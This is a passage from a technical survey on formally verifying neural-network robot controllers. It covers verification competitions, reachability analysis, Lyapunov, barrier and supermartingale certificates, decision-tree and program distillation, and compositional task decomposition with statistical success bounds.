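α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the checks within the time limits, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came a close second. A team at Stony Brook University that included Stanley Bak, who had earlier found collisions in the ACAS Xu loop, made it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It combines several known techniques with a fast branch-and-bound solver that the team thinks may be new. This suggests that building a strong verifier no longer takes years of specialist programming.

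The errors matter because a false proof is worse than no proof, but the published counts do not separate false proofs from other mistakes, such as claiming a violation without a valid counterexample. A late bug in Agate, for example, spoiled its counterexamples. The organizers can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or they already know the right answer. Otherwise, the false proof counts as correct.

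Two sets of problems address this. One consists of networks that encode logic puzzles with known answers. The other, SoundnessBench, includes networks with hidden counterexamples that the usual search methods have trouble finding. In the long term, Ladner and colleagues want tools to output each proof in a form that a separate program can check. Engineers would then have to trust only the checker, which could be much simpler than the verifier, and it would matter less whether a person or an AI model wrote the verifier.

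Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers model the network in exact real arithmetic, but a robot's computer rounds after every operation. In 2026 the competition stopped accepting counterexamples whose inputs slightly violated the constraints, because a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) addresses rounding by verifying the code that runs the network. It provides 912 test programs with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks.

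### What the network sizes mean

The figure of 138 million parameters comes from an image classifier, and some of the checks on it change only a single pixel. The competition's controllers are much smaller. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters, and those in a set of common control tasks have between 1,000 and 4,000. The difficulty of a check depends on the range of inputs as well as the size of the network, so verifying a huge classifier on slight changes to one photograph does not show that a verifier could handle an equally large policy over everything a robot might see.

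Verification also requires someone to define the set of inputs, which is harder for policies that use cameras. An engineer can write down a margin around a laser reading, but nobody can describe "every image that contains a person" as limits on the brightness of each pixel.

One of the competition's problems, in which a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images, shows a partial way around this. The researchers put a second network in front of the first to generate an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing other changes in the scene, so the verifier has to cover ranges of only four numbers. The proof applies only to images the second network can generate, and engineers would have to show separately that these include what the real camera will see.

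### Following the policy over time

A verifier can check a closed-loop property using reachability analysis. It starts with the set of all states the robot might begin in and bounds the actions the policy could take from them. It then uses a model of how the robot moves to compute a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats the process from that set. If none of the sets up to step T includes a collision, the modelled robot cannot collide within T steps.

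Each set is usually somewhat too large, and the next step starts from the enlarged set. Suppose the warehouse robot begins within 10 centimetres of the middle of an aisle, and at each step its policy removes half of the remaining offset x, so that

new x = x − 0.5x

After ten steps, the robot is within a tenth of a millimetre of the middle. But a verifier that bounds the two terms separately, as interval arithmetic does, puts the first between −10 and 10 and the second between −5 and 5, so the new offset could be anywhere from −15 to 15. The range grows by half at every step. After ten steps, it extends 5.8 metres to each side, so the verifier cannot rule out a collision with the shelves.

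Linear bounds would solve this example, because x − 0.5x is exactly 0.5x. With a real network and a robot that turns and skids, some excess remains at each step. Tools limit its growth by replacing boxes with more flexible shapes that represent how quantities such as position and speed depend on each other. They can also divide the starting set into pieces. For a drone, the tool CROWN-Reach used 1,024 pieces.

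A separate annual competition, ARCH-COMP, tests such tools on neural networks that control simulated machines. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four tools did on 12 tasks. The networks had at most 1,000 units, and no task lasted longer than 40 seconds. The results varied widely:

| Task | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance when the car ahead brakes | 5 s | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
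| Bring a drone to a set height and hold it there | 5 s | CORA took 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach 58 minutes; JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting range a hundredth as wide |
| Balance a pole on a cart | 10 s | CORA proved it for starting ranges 40% as wide; no tool proved the full version |
| Keep a spacecraft below a speed limit while docking | 40 s | No tool proved it; JuliaReach succeeded with half the range of starting speeds |

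In the pole task, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a 10-second run has 500 steps. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this high frequency makes the bounds looser. CORA's version narrows the starting range of each of four variables to 40% of its original width, so it covers less than 3% of the original starting states.

The docking policy is one of the few in the competition that came from reinforcement learning. In CORA's analysis, the simulated runs looked stable, but the computed set of states "explodes over time". The organizers attributed the difficulty to the requirement, a speed limit that changes with the distance to the other spacecraft. The policy may well be safe, but so far no tool has proved it safe for the whole starting set.

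Reachability tools also found real failures. One task was to check VerticalCAS, a system related to ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. The two aircraft must never come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. Two tools proved that this requirement held over ten one-second steps for one of the four starting climb rates, even if the pilot always responded in the worst allowed way. For two other climb rates, they found violations even when the pilot responded in an average way. Engineers can use such counterexamples to find when the advice comes too late or is wrong.

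The verification result can also depend on small details of how the system is modeled. Three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into a safe range of angles within half a second and keeps it there for the next half-second. The fourth, immrax, found a violation. In its analysis, the network was modeled as updating its command continuously, while the other analyses used an update every 0.05 seconds.

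Progress has been slower here than for single-step checks. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covers the same 12 tasks and four tools as the previous year's report, plus one more tool. The four returning tools could prove and disprove essentially the same things as the year before, although JuliaReach had become much faster on several tasks.

### The objection about long runs

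A policy can pass every single-step check and still fail over a long run. Engineers may still be tempted to rely on single-step checks because the tools for them are so much stronger.

The history of ACAS Xu supports the objection. Reluplex proved that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and on a collision course. Bak and Tran later found situations in which the aircraft collide anyway. Both results can hold because advice to turn can satisfy the proven property and still come too late.

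Some requirements concern only single steps. If a robot must never command a speed above 0.3 metres per second when its sensors detect a person within one metre, a single-step proof covers that requirement completely. The proof does not show that the motors obey the command or that the sensors detect the person.

A single-step check can sometimes prove a property of runs of any length. Suppose a verifier shows that whenever the robot is within 10 centimetres of the middle of the aisle, it will still be within 10 centimetres after the next step. The same argument applies to every later step, so a robot that starts inside this zone never leaves it. The verifier considers just one step from every state in the zone, so it doesn't have to compute a chain of growing sets.

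To run this check, the engineers combine the policy with a model of the robot's motion and give the verifier the result as if it were one large network. Li, Zhong and colleagues describe how α,β-CROWN handles such combinations, including ones with a Lyapunov or barrier certificate, a function whose properties prove stability or safety. VNN-COMP 2026 included two sets of these problems alongside its image classifiers. In one set, the verifier has to show that for every state within given limits, the system meets its safety constraint and cannot leave the safe zone.

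The reply works only if the engineers can find a suitable zone or certificate, and the examples in that set of problems have just two to six state variables. The engineers also need an accurate model of the robot's motion, which model-free training does not supply.

The training method also affects how easily a verifier can handle a policy. In another ARCH-COMP task, a robot must drive around an obstacle to a goal within six seconds. The organizers provided two policies with the same network structure, the first trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and the second by a method that uses sets of possible states instead of single points. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first policy and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. JuliaReach could not verify the first but verified the second in 7.6 seconds.

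## The case for training controllers that are built to be checked

The training method affects how easy a policy is to verify, so some researchers conclude that engineers should think about verification before training starts. One approach is to train the controller together with a certificate, a function whose properties prove that the controller works. Another is to use a controller simpler than a neural network, such as a decision tree or a short program.

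### Lyapunov and barrier functions

A Lyapunov function V gives every state a number that acts like a measure of energy. Suppose the warehouse robot should settle at a target state x*, such as standing still in the middle of an aisle. Within some region around x*, V has to meet three conditions:

- V(x*) = 0.
- V(x) > 0 for every other state x.
- V(next state) < V(x) for every state x other than x*, when the controller chooses the action.

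The robot must also stay in the region where these conditions hold. Engineers usually ensure this by choosing a limit ρ and considering only the states with V below ρ. Since V always falls, a robot that starts below the limit stays below it. The region of attraction is the set of states from which the robot is sure to reach its target, and the proof covers part of it.

Yang, Dai and colleagues use a stricter third condition in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024), which also shows how quickly the robot settles:

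V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x)

With κ = 0.1, V falls by at least 10% per step, so after 50 steps it is below 1% of its starting value. The verifier checks only one step from each state, but the result holds for runs of any length.

A barrier function h proves safety instead of arrival. It is positive inside a safe set, zero on the edge and negative outside. A tutorial by Li and colleagues gives the condition for continuous motion, which limits how fast h may fall. For a controller that acts in steps, the equivalent is

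h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) h(x)

where α is between 0 and 1. If h is not negative now, it will not be negative after the next step either. Suppose h is the robot's distance from the nearest shelf minus a 10-centimetre margin, and α is 0.2. When the robot is a metre from the margin, it may move up to 20 centimetres closer in one step. When it is 10 centimetres from the margin, it may move only 2 centimetres closer. A robot that never moved would satisfy this condition, so engineers need a separate proof that it gets anywhere. They can also use barrier functions during operation, to replace unsafe actions.

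### A worked example

Consider a system with a single state variable x, whose next value is

x′ = 1.2x + u

Without control, x grows by 20% per step, as a tilting pole falls faster the further it leans. The controller sets u = −0.5x to bring x back to zero, but the motor can only supply u between −1 and 1.

Let V = x². If x is between −2 and 2, the motor can deliver the full command, so x′ = 0.7x and V falls by 51%. If x is above 2, the motor gives its maximum and x′ = 1.2x − 1, which is smaller than x only if x < 5. At x = 5, the motor's maximum output only cancels the growth. The same holds for negative values, so V falls from every nonzero starting point with |x| below 5, and x converges to zero.

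Now suppose the engineers measured the coefficient slightly wrong, and it is really 1.3. The motor then wins only if 0.3x < 1, so the limit drops to about 3.3. A start at x = 4 is inside the region that the proof covers, but the real system diverges:

| Step | x if the coefficient is 1.2 | x if the coefficient is 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 3.80 | 4.20 |
| 2 | 3.56 | 4.46 |
| 5 | 2.51 | 5.81 |
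| 10 | 0.49 | 12.52 |

The proof is correct, but it is about a different system. An 8% error in the coefficient removed a third of the region. The engineers could have avoided this by proving that V falls for every coefficient from 1.2 to 1.3. That proof would cover only starts up to 3.3, but it would hold for the real system.

### Training against counterexamples

It was easy to guess that x² would work here, but for a drone with a neural network controller, researchers usually train a second network to serve as V. Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) did this in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, using a verifier that either certifies the Lyapunov condition or returns counterexamples for improving both networks. This method is called counterexample-guided training.

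Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, describe a recent version:

1. Engineers use a model of the system to compute a conventional linear controller, and the controller network learns to copy it.
2. The certificate network trains on this controller, so that V takes on a reasonable shape.
3. The two networks train together. At regular intervals, the program searches for states where V fails to fall and adds them to the training data.
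4. The verifier checks the whole region. If it finds counterexamples, the program adds those too and returns to step 3.

For each state in the data, the networks have to reduce the penalty

max(0, V(next state) − V(x) + δ)

where δ is the desired fall in V. If δ is 0.1 and V rises from 4.0 to 4.3, the penalty is 0.4. If V falls by at least 0.1, the penalty is zero. Starting from a copied controller matters because joint training from random weights often fails.

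The search in step 3 can take little compute. It starts from many random states and repeatedly moves each one in the direction that makes the violation worse. Yang and colleagues found that such searches were enough to guide training, so they ran the slower verifier only afterward.

The two networks can also satisfy the conditions without proving anything useful, just as a policy can earn a high reward without doing its task. Designers have to watch for both. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, point out that if V is large almost everywhere, hardly any state lies below the limit ρ, so the proof covers very little. They add a penalty when the region the proof covers is too small.

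Controllers are also easier to verify when the condition they must meet is less strict. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout a box of states, including states from which the system might never recover. Yang and colleagues require it to fall only where V is below ρ. Under the older condition, their search always found counterexamples for a planar quadrotor, a drone that moves in a vertical plane, but the new condition let them verify it.

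*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tests how much the starting point matters. Its method first trains a roughly working controller and certificate, then refines both with counterexamples. On two systems, a pole on a cart and a planar quadrotor, training with counterexamples alone never worked. The first stage alone produced controllers that reached the target in every sampled run, but a search still found states where V did not fall. With both stages, all five attempts on the pole ended in a formal proof. For the quadrotor, the search found no more counterexamples, but the verifier could not prove convergence.

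The first stage resembles actor-critic learning. The certificate network learns to estimate the system's distance from the target, summed over the rest of its run and mapped to a range from 0 to 1. A state from which the system never reaches the target scores 1. Like a critic, the network learns partly from its own estimates for later states, but a verifier then checks it.

### Training on bounds

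A verifier computes bounds over whole sets of points, unlike a search for counterexamples, which tests points individually. Two controllers that behave identically can therefore differ in how tightly a verifier can bound them. With interval arithmetic, for example, a controller that halves the robot's offset directly is easier to verify than one that subtracts half the offset from the full offset.

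Shi and colleagues therefore train on the bounds, which is called certified training. They divide the states into boxes. For each box, the program computes an upper limit on how badly any state in it could violate the Lyapunov condition, then adjusts the networks to lower that limit. If the limit is still above zero, the program cuts the box in half, which concentrates effort on the states that are hardest to verify.

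For the planar quadrotor, training started with 46,336 boxes and ended with 29 million. By then, the bounds proved the condition in 95.6% of them. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved it in the rest by splitting them further. Verification took 144 seconds from scratch and 49 seconds when it reused the boxes from training. On a harder version with a range sensor, verification from scratch had not finished after 12 hours, while reusing the boxes took 0.8 hours.

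The next table compares these results with those of Yang and colleagues. Each percentage is the verified region's volume divided by the volume of the box of states that Shi and colleagues studied.

| System | State variables | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a strong motor | 2 | 42%, 33 seconds | 88%, 1.8 seconds |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | not tested | 8.4%, 2.7 seconds |
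| Aircraft that takes off vertically | 6 | not tested | 0.9%, 16 seconds |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 0.06%, 1.1 hours | 1.0%, 49 seconds |
| Planar quadrotor with a range sensor | 8 | 0.0007%, 8.9 hours | 0.1%, 0.8 hours |

The range-sensor version has eight variables because the drone has to estimate its own state, and the proof must cover the errors in that estimate.

The verified regions are wider than the small percentages suggest. A region half as wide as the box in each of six directions fills only 1/64 of it, or 1.6%. The quadrotor's 1.0% is equivalent to a region about 46% as wide as the box in every direction. Still, a proof for 1% of the states leaves out many that a real drone might reach in a gust of wind.

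### How far certificates scale

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) shows the effect of system size using a ring of connected parts, each with one state variable. The verified share of the states was 87% with two parts, 30% with four, 6% with six and 0.85% with eight. The same geometric effect explains part of this drop, but the equivalent width also fell, from 93% of the box's width to 55%. With a conventional linear controller, the verified share was 26% to 35% smaller, depending on the number of parts.

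Controllers are harder to verify in continuous time than in discrete time steps. Shi and colleagues verified the pole on a cart in 2.7 seconds, but they used a discrete-time model. The two-stage method of Li and colleagues treats time as continuous, and verifying its pole controller took 21 hours, though for a much larger region. For a six-variable quadrotor, it took 58 hours to prove only that the quadrotor never leaves a certain set of states. A twelve-variable quadrotor reached its target in every one of more than a million sampled runs, but longer searches often still found counterexamples to the Lyapunov condition.

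Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, verified a controller for a ten-variable quadrotor after less than ten minutes of training. They prove a different property, called contraction, which means that any two runs get closer at a guaranteed rate. If the drone starts slightly off a planned path, it returns to that path. The proof applies only while both runs stay within the verified region, and contraction alone does not guarantee that they will.

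Their method saves time partly through algebra. Checking the condition directly would mean testing every extreme case of a 10 × 10 table of uncertain numbers, which is more than 10³⁰ cases. A mathematical shortcut reduces this to 1,024. They also rearrange the condition so that fewer terms appear twice. In a small example where the answer must not be positive, interval arithmetic gives a range from −5.75 to 1.5 for the usual formula. Rearranging it into an equivalent formula narrows the range to −5 to 0, which proves that the answer is never positive.

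These systems are still small beside the humanoid that Liao and colleagues trained, whose sensors report 64 numbers at each step.

### Certificates for random systems

If wheels slip or wind gusts at random, V may rise at some steps even under a good controller. A supermartingale allows such rises because only its expected next value must be no higher than its current value. In *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2021), Lechner, Zikelic, Chatterjee and Henzinger use neural networks as supermartingales.

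Suppose the warehouse robot is x centimetres from the middle of an aisle. At each step its controller removes 30% of the offset, but the wheels slip sideways by a random amount, normally distributed with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. With V = x², the expected next value is

E[V(next state)] = 0.49x² + 1

When the robot is more than 3 centimetres off, V falls by at least 3.59 per step on average. If it starts 5 centimetres off, V begins at 25, so the robot needs at most 25 / 3.59 ≈ 7 steps on average to get back within 3 centimetres.

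V also puts an upper limit on the chance of a collision on the way back. Suppose the shelves are 50 centimetres from the middle, where V is 2,500. The average of V over all runs cannot rise above its starting value of 25. If more than 1% of runs hit a shelf before getting back within 3 centimetres of the middle, those runs alone would push the average above 25. The chance of a collision is therefore at most 1%.

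The true chance is far smaller, and a better certificate can prove a tighter limit. V = x⁴ also falls on average whenever the robot is more than 3 centimetres off. Its value is 625 at the start and 6,250,000 at the shelves, which lowers the limit to 0.01%. The controller is the same in both cases, so a weak guarantee may be due to a poor certificate rather than a dangerous robot.

*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a related theorem for systems that move continuously under random disturbances. A suitable certificate guarantees a probability of at least 1 − 1/β that the system reaches its goal without entering an unsafe set. A guarantee of 99% therefore needs β = 100, and one of 99.99% needs β = 10,000. β plays the same role as the ratio between V at the shelves and V at the start. This form suits requirements such as "with a probability of at least 0.99, deliver the bin without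 a collision".

*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) examines how a value function can itself be a supermartingale. Suppose a robot receives −1 for every step until it reaches its goal, with no discounting. The exact value, with its sign reversed, is the expected number of steps left. That number falls by exactly one per step on average, which proves that the robot will reach its goal. A learned estimate of this number can prove the same thing even if it is inaccurate, as long as it falls by at least some fixed amount on average from every state outside the goal. But to check this, a verifier needs to know the probability of each next state, which model-free training does not establish.

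### Is the certificate worth trusting?

One objection is that the certificate adds another network to verify, which can be larger than the controller. Ledesma Martin and Pauli used controllers with 177 parameters and neural certificates with 321 to 342.

A larger certificate makes the check slower but does not weaken the proof. The verifier examines the controller, certificate and model together, and if the conditions hold, the proof is valid however the program found V. Researchers can also build some conditions into the network's structure. Most of the certificates that Ledesma Martin and Pauli tested are zero at the target and positive elsewhere whatever their weights, so the verifier only has to check that V falls.

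A certificate can also be a simple quadratic function, a generalisation of x² to several variables, instead of a neural network. Ledesma Martin and Pauli compared such a function with several kinds of network. For a vehicle following a circular path, the quadratic certificate covered an average area of 56 and the best network 24. For a pendulum, the quadratic certificate covered 324 and the best network 821.

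Proofs of this kind often exclude a small region around the target, where V is nearly flat and rounding errors make the check difficult. Ledesma Martin and Pauli exclude this region, so they do not prove that the system settles exactly on its target. This hardly matters if the robot stays within a millimetre of the target.

Mistakes in the method or the software are more serious. Yang and colleagues found that the verification code of Wu and colleagues (2023) skipped parts of the region for an aircraft, and that training no longer worked after they corrected it. Li and colleagues, in their work on two-stage training, report that two earlier methods produced controllers that did not hold the system still at its target, so the methods' convergence guarantees were unsound. The argument for independent proof checkers applies here as much as it does to verifiers of single networks.

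### The need for a model

Shi and colleagues assume that engineers know how the system moves, and the example with coefficients 1.2 and 1.3 shows what can happen if they are wrong. Sometimes researchers simplify the model on purpose. In one set of VNN-COMP 2026 problems described by Ladner and colleagues, a small neural network replaces the equations of a planar quadrotor so that verifiers only have to handle ReLU functions. A proof then covers the approximation, and engineers would also have to bound the difference between the two models to apply it to the original equations.

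In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) estimate the model from measurements. Engineers list the terms that might appear in the equations, such as x, x² or sin x, and the program calculates how much each one contributes. If the measurements contain errors, the method looks for a certificate that works for every model consistent with the data.

In the earlier example, suppose the engineers know that x′ = ax + u but not the value of a. They start at x = 2, apply u = −1 and measure a next state of 1.6, which gives a = 1.3. If the measurement could be off by 0.1, a could be anywhere from 1.25 to 1.35. A proof for all of these values covers starting states up to about 2.9, so the engineers would not wrongly declare x = 4 safe. The proof still does not cover the real system if that system contains a term the engineers left out, such as x³.

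Engineers can allow for other errors by treating them as disturbances, and the tutorial by Li and colleagues gives a condition for doing so. Suppose the controller reduces V by at least 10% at each step, while a disturbance can add at most 2. When V is 20, the reduction is at least 2, which is enough to offset the disturbance. The system therefore cannot leave the region where V is at most 20, or any larger region in which both assumptions hold. This approach requires a limit on the error instead of exact knowledge of the dynamics, but engineers still have to justify that limit.

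The training methods use a model to initialize the controller, find counterexamples and check the result, so certificates are more an alternative to model-free learning than a way to complete it. Most of these experiments also have simple goals, such as hovering in place or following a path. A robot that has to find a bin, avoid people and return to a packing station would need several certificates and a reason to believe they work together.

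### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree chooses an action through a series of simple tests. A tree for the warehouse robot might first check whether a person is within one metre and, if so, set the speed to 0.3 metres per second. If not, it might check whether there is an obstacle ahead. Each path ends in a leaf, which specifies an action.

What such a tree does in a single step is easy to verify because each leaf covers a simple set of inputs. To prove that the robot never exceeds 0.3 metres per second near a person, a program only has to check the leaves that apply when a person is near. A tree with 1,000 leaves needs at most 1,000 checks, far fewer than the possible on-off combinations of units in even a small ReLU network.

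Trees are hard to train directly by reinforcement learning because a small change to a question can suddenly change the action for many states. An algorithm called VIPER instead trains a neural network first and then copies it into a tree:

1. The network controls the robot, and the program records the states it visits and the actions it chooses.
2. The program fits a tree to these examples.
3. The tree controls the robot. For each state it reaches, the program records what the network would have done.
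4. The program adds these examples to the data, fits a new tree and repeats the process.
5. It keeps the tree that performs best in test runs, which engineers can then verify.

The third step is necessary because the tree makes mistakes that the network does not. If the tree turns too late and ends up close to a shelf, it has to recover, but the network's own runs may contain no examples of how.

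VIPER also gives more weight to states where a mistake would do more harm. In an open aisle, the network's action values for turning left and right might be 18.0 and 17.9. Beside a shelf they might be 18 and −50. The gaps are 0.1 and 68, so the state beside the shelf counts 680 times as much. Without this weighting, a small tree could match the network in 99% of states and still choose the wrong action in the few where a mistake does the most harm. The weights depend on learned action values, which can be inaccurate. Inaccurate values may lead to a worse tree, but they cannot invalidate a proof about the finished tree.

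A small tree usually loses some performance. Take the system x′ = 1.2x + u again, and replace its controller with a tree that has three leaves:

- If x is above 0.5, u = −1.
- If x is below −0.5, u = 1.
- Otherwise, u = 0.

If |x| starts below 5, this tree brings x to within 0.6 of zero and keeps it there. Anyone can check this by hand. In the middle leaf, x grows by 20% per step, so it can reach at most 0.6 before the next correction. In the outer leaves, x moves back toward zero and overshoots by no more than 0.4. The original controller brings x to zero, while the tree leaves it drifting back and forth. The tree is good enough if x must stay within 1 of zero, but it needs more leaves with gentler actions to keep x within 0.1.

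The number of leaves can grow quickly with the number of variables. Dividing each variable into ten ranges takes ten leaves for one variable and a million for six. Nobody can read a million leaves, so a large tree may be no easier to understand than a network. A computer may still be able to verify the tree by examining the leaves one at a time. For a closed-loop property, however, it also has to follow the robot from leaf to leaf, which requires a model of how the robot moves.

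Decision trees are also a poor fit for camera images. An engineer learns very little from a test of one pixel's brightness. The tree could test whether a person is ahead, but then a neural network would probably have to detect the person, and engineers would have to check that network too.

### Controllers written as programs

A program can express some controllers more compactly than a tree. The rule "u = −0.5x, limited to between −1 and 1" fits on one line, while a tree with a fixed action in each leaf can only approximate it. Verma and colleagues proposed programmatic reinforcement learning in 2018 to find such programs.

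The designers first choose a small programming language, which might contain sensor readings, arithmetic, "if" statements and standard control formulas. They then use ordinary reinforcement learning to train a neural network as a guide. A search program looks for code that chooses actions similar to the network's, runs that code to see which new states it reaches, and compares the two in those states as well. This continues until changes to the code no longer help.

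The language has to be rich enough to express a good controller, but if it is too rich, the search becomes slow and the resulting code may be hard to read. The program may also perform worse than the network, particularly if the network relies on small adjustments that no short formula can reproduce.

Engineers can apply existing software tools, such as model checking, to the finished code. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes model checking as exploring every possible execution of a discrete model of a program. It also describes formal synthesis, which generates a correct-by-construction program from the specification.

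A language model can also write a controller as code and revise it after failed test runs, which could replace much of the search. The model can add comments that explain each part, but a comment may be wrong, and readable code can still contain errors. Engineers therefore have to verify the program as they would one written by a person.

Readable code makes some faults easier to repair. If the robot takes corners too tightly, an engineer may be able to find the number that controls its turning and change it without retraining the controller. The engineer then has to rerun the checks, because a wider turn around one shelf could bring the robot too close to another.

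## The case for dividing the task into separately tested parts

Engineers usually verify a complicated machine by dividing it into parts, agreeing on what each part receives and must deliver, and testing the parts separately. Neary and colleagues propose building learned systems in the same way. Engineers would train several policies for shorter stretches of a task instead of one policy for the whole task, test each policy, and calculate how reliable the combination will be.

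### Parts and their specifications

For the warehouse robot, one part might drive from the charging dock to the mouth of an aisle, another from there to a shelf, and a third from the shelf to the packing station. Four things define each part:

- Entry conditions, the set of states in which the part may start.
- Exit conditions, the set of states that count as finishing.
- A time limit, in steps.
- A policy, the only one of the four that comes from training.

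The subtask specification adds a minimum success probability, p. It requires that

P(reach an exit state within the time limit, starting from s) ≥ p for every entry state s

For example, the second part might have to bring the robot to the shelf within 600 steps with a probability of at least 0.99, from any starting position within 20 centimetres of the aisle's centre line and any starting speed below half a metre per second. If a collision ends the run, a robot that collides on the way never reaches the shelf, so this requirement also limits the probability of such a collision to 0.01.

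The parts must also fit together. If any exit state of one part is an entry state of another, then every exit state of the first part must be an entry state of the second. The second part can then take over wherever the first one finishes.

This arrangement can make the reward much simpler. Neary and colleagues suggest giving a part a reward of 1 when it first reaches an exit state and 0 otherwise. The part's expected undiscounted return is then the success probability in the specification.

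### The high-level model

A second, higher-level policy chooses which part to run next. To plan it, Neary and colleagues build a small Markov decision process called the high-level model. This model has a goal state, a failure state, and one state for each group of real states from which the same parts can start. Running a part leads to the next group with probability p and to the failure state with probability 1 − p.

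The model contains only one number for each part, so it stays small however large the policy networks are. Standard algorithms can therefore find the best route through it and calculate that route's success probability. Hierarchical reinforcement learning also divides tasks into parts, but mainly to learn faster, and it usually learns from rewards which part to choose, without building such a model.

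The main theorem is that the real system succeeds at least as often as the high-level model predicts, provided every part meets its specification. Suppose a route has three parts with minimum probabilities of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.97. The first part reaches an exit state at least 98% of the time. Every exit state is an entry state for the second part, which succeeds from any of them at least 99% of the time, and so on. The whole route therefore succeeds with a probability of at least

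0.98 × 0.99 × 0.97 ≈ 0.941

Engineers don't have to assume that the parts fail independently. Even if the first part often finishes in an awkward position, the second part's minimum success rate already covers that position.

### Dividing a requirement of 0.95

Engineers usually start with a requirement for the whole task and need to work out how reliable each part must be. Neary and colleagues use an optimization program to find the minimum success probabilities with the smallest sum that still allows some route to succeed with a probability of 0.95. On a route with four untrained parts, the sum is smallest when all four probabilities are equal, at 0.95^(1/4) ≈ 0.987. Parts off the route get a requirement of zero and need no training.

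The program then trains the part that is furthest below its requirement, runs it 300 times to measure its success rate, and solves the optimization problem again. A part that exceeds its requirement lowers the requirements for the others. If two of the four parts reach almost 1.00, the other two need only about 0.975.

If a part uses up its training budget, the program treats that part's latest measured success rate as its maximum and solves the problem again. The new solution may require higher success rates from other parts or take a different route. If no combination can reach a success probability of 0.95, the program reports that the problem has no solution. The engineers can then accept a lower probability, allow more training, or divide the task further.

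### The labyrinth experiments

Neary and colleagues tested the method in a labyrinth of rooms, some containing lava. The player starts in the top left corner and has to reach the bottom left corner with a probability of at least 0.95. Touching lava ends the run. The player can turn left, turn right or step forward, and each action has a 10% chance of producing the result of a different action. The researchers defined 12 parts, each crossing a room.

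The shortest route goes straight down through the lava rooms and uses four parts. After 600,000 training steps, the program required success rates of about 1.00 from two of them and 0.97 from the other two. One of these, which had to cross the upper lava room, reached only 0.88 after its maximum of 500,000 steps because the player sometimes slipped.

The program then switched to a route of five parts that avoids the lava, and required a success rate of 0.99 from each part. Once all five met this requirement, the success rate of the whole system rose above 0.95. The success rates that the high-level model predicted during training closely matched those measured by running the whole system.

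Training took fewer than 2 million steps, compared with roughly 30 million for a single policy that learned the whole task. Neary and colleagues say the comparison is not fair, because their method was given the entry and exit conditions in advance. Their step counts also leave out the test runs. At 50,000 training steps per round, 1.4 million steps correspond to 28 rounds and about 8,400 test runs.

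The researchers repeated the experiment with ten random seeds, and every system met the requirement by about 1.4 million steps. The lava policy varied much more, crossing the room about 80% of the time in some runs and never learning to cross in others. The method worked in both cases because another route was available.

In a second version, the player rolls a ball by pushing it in any direction. The extended 2023 paper reports that the divided system met the requirement after 450,000 steps, while a single policy still failed after more than 13 million. Dividing a task reduces the problem of designing a reward but does not always remove it. In this version the simple reward was no longer enough, so the researchers added a penalty that grew with the distance to the exit. They then added another for touching lava, so that the policy would not learn to roll the ball into it to end the run and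 stop losing points.

### Camera images and reused parts

The 2023 paper also tested policies whose only input is a small colour image of the player's immediate surroundings. The policy for the upper lava room did better this time, at 0.94, and the high-level model predicted 0.91 for the whole route. That was still below 0.95, so the program again switched to the route around the lava.

The high-level model did not have to change for this experiment, although a network that takes images as input is much harder to verify directly than one that takes a position. But the system also has to detect when a part has finished. A robot that receives only images may be unable to detect that it has reached an exit state, and Neary and colleagues assume that some mechanism does this. In a warehouse, that mechanism would need its own verification.

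Another experiment used four labyrinths built from the same six rooms. The researchers gave each policy, as input, its position relative to the start of its own part, so it could cross the same room wherever that room appeared. The first labyrinth needed three parts and 150,000 training steps. The second reused two of those parts and needed one new part. In the fourth, every part came from an earlier labyrinth, so without taking any steps there, the program predicted that the system would meet the requirement.

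Dividing the task addresses one difficulty with retraining. If engineers replace a policy that takes corners too tightly, they have to test only the new one, as long as its entry and exit conditions stay the same. The measurements of the other parts remain valid only if the surroundings also stay the same, so a room with the same floor plan but a wetter floor would need new tests.

### How much 300 test runs can support

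The theorem is about true success probabilities, but engineers have only estimates. Suppose each of the five parts on the safe route succeeds in 297 of 300 test runs, a rate of 0.99. Multiplying the five rates gives 0.951, just above the requirement.

Neary and colleagues mention that Hoeffding's inequality can give a high-confidence range for each rate. With n test runs, the true rate is, with confidence 1 − α, at least

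measured rate − √( ln(1/α) / 2n )

For 300 runs and 99% confidence, the margin is 0.088. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives a much smaller margin when failures are rare:

| Calculation | Each part | All five parts |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rate | 0.990 | 0.951 |
| Exact binomial bound | 0.967 | 0.845 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 0.902 | 0.598 |

If each bound holds with 99% confidence, all five hold together with at least 95% confidence. Even with the better calculation, the tests support a success rate of only about 0.845 for the whole route, below the required 0.95.

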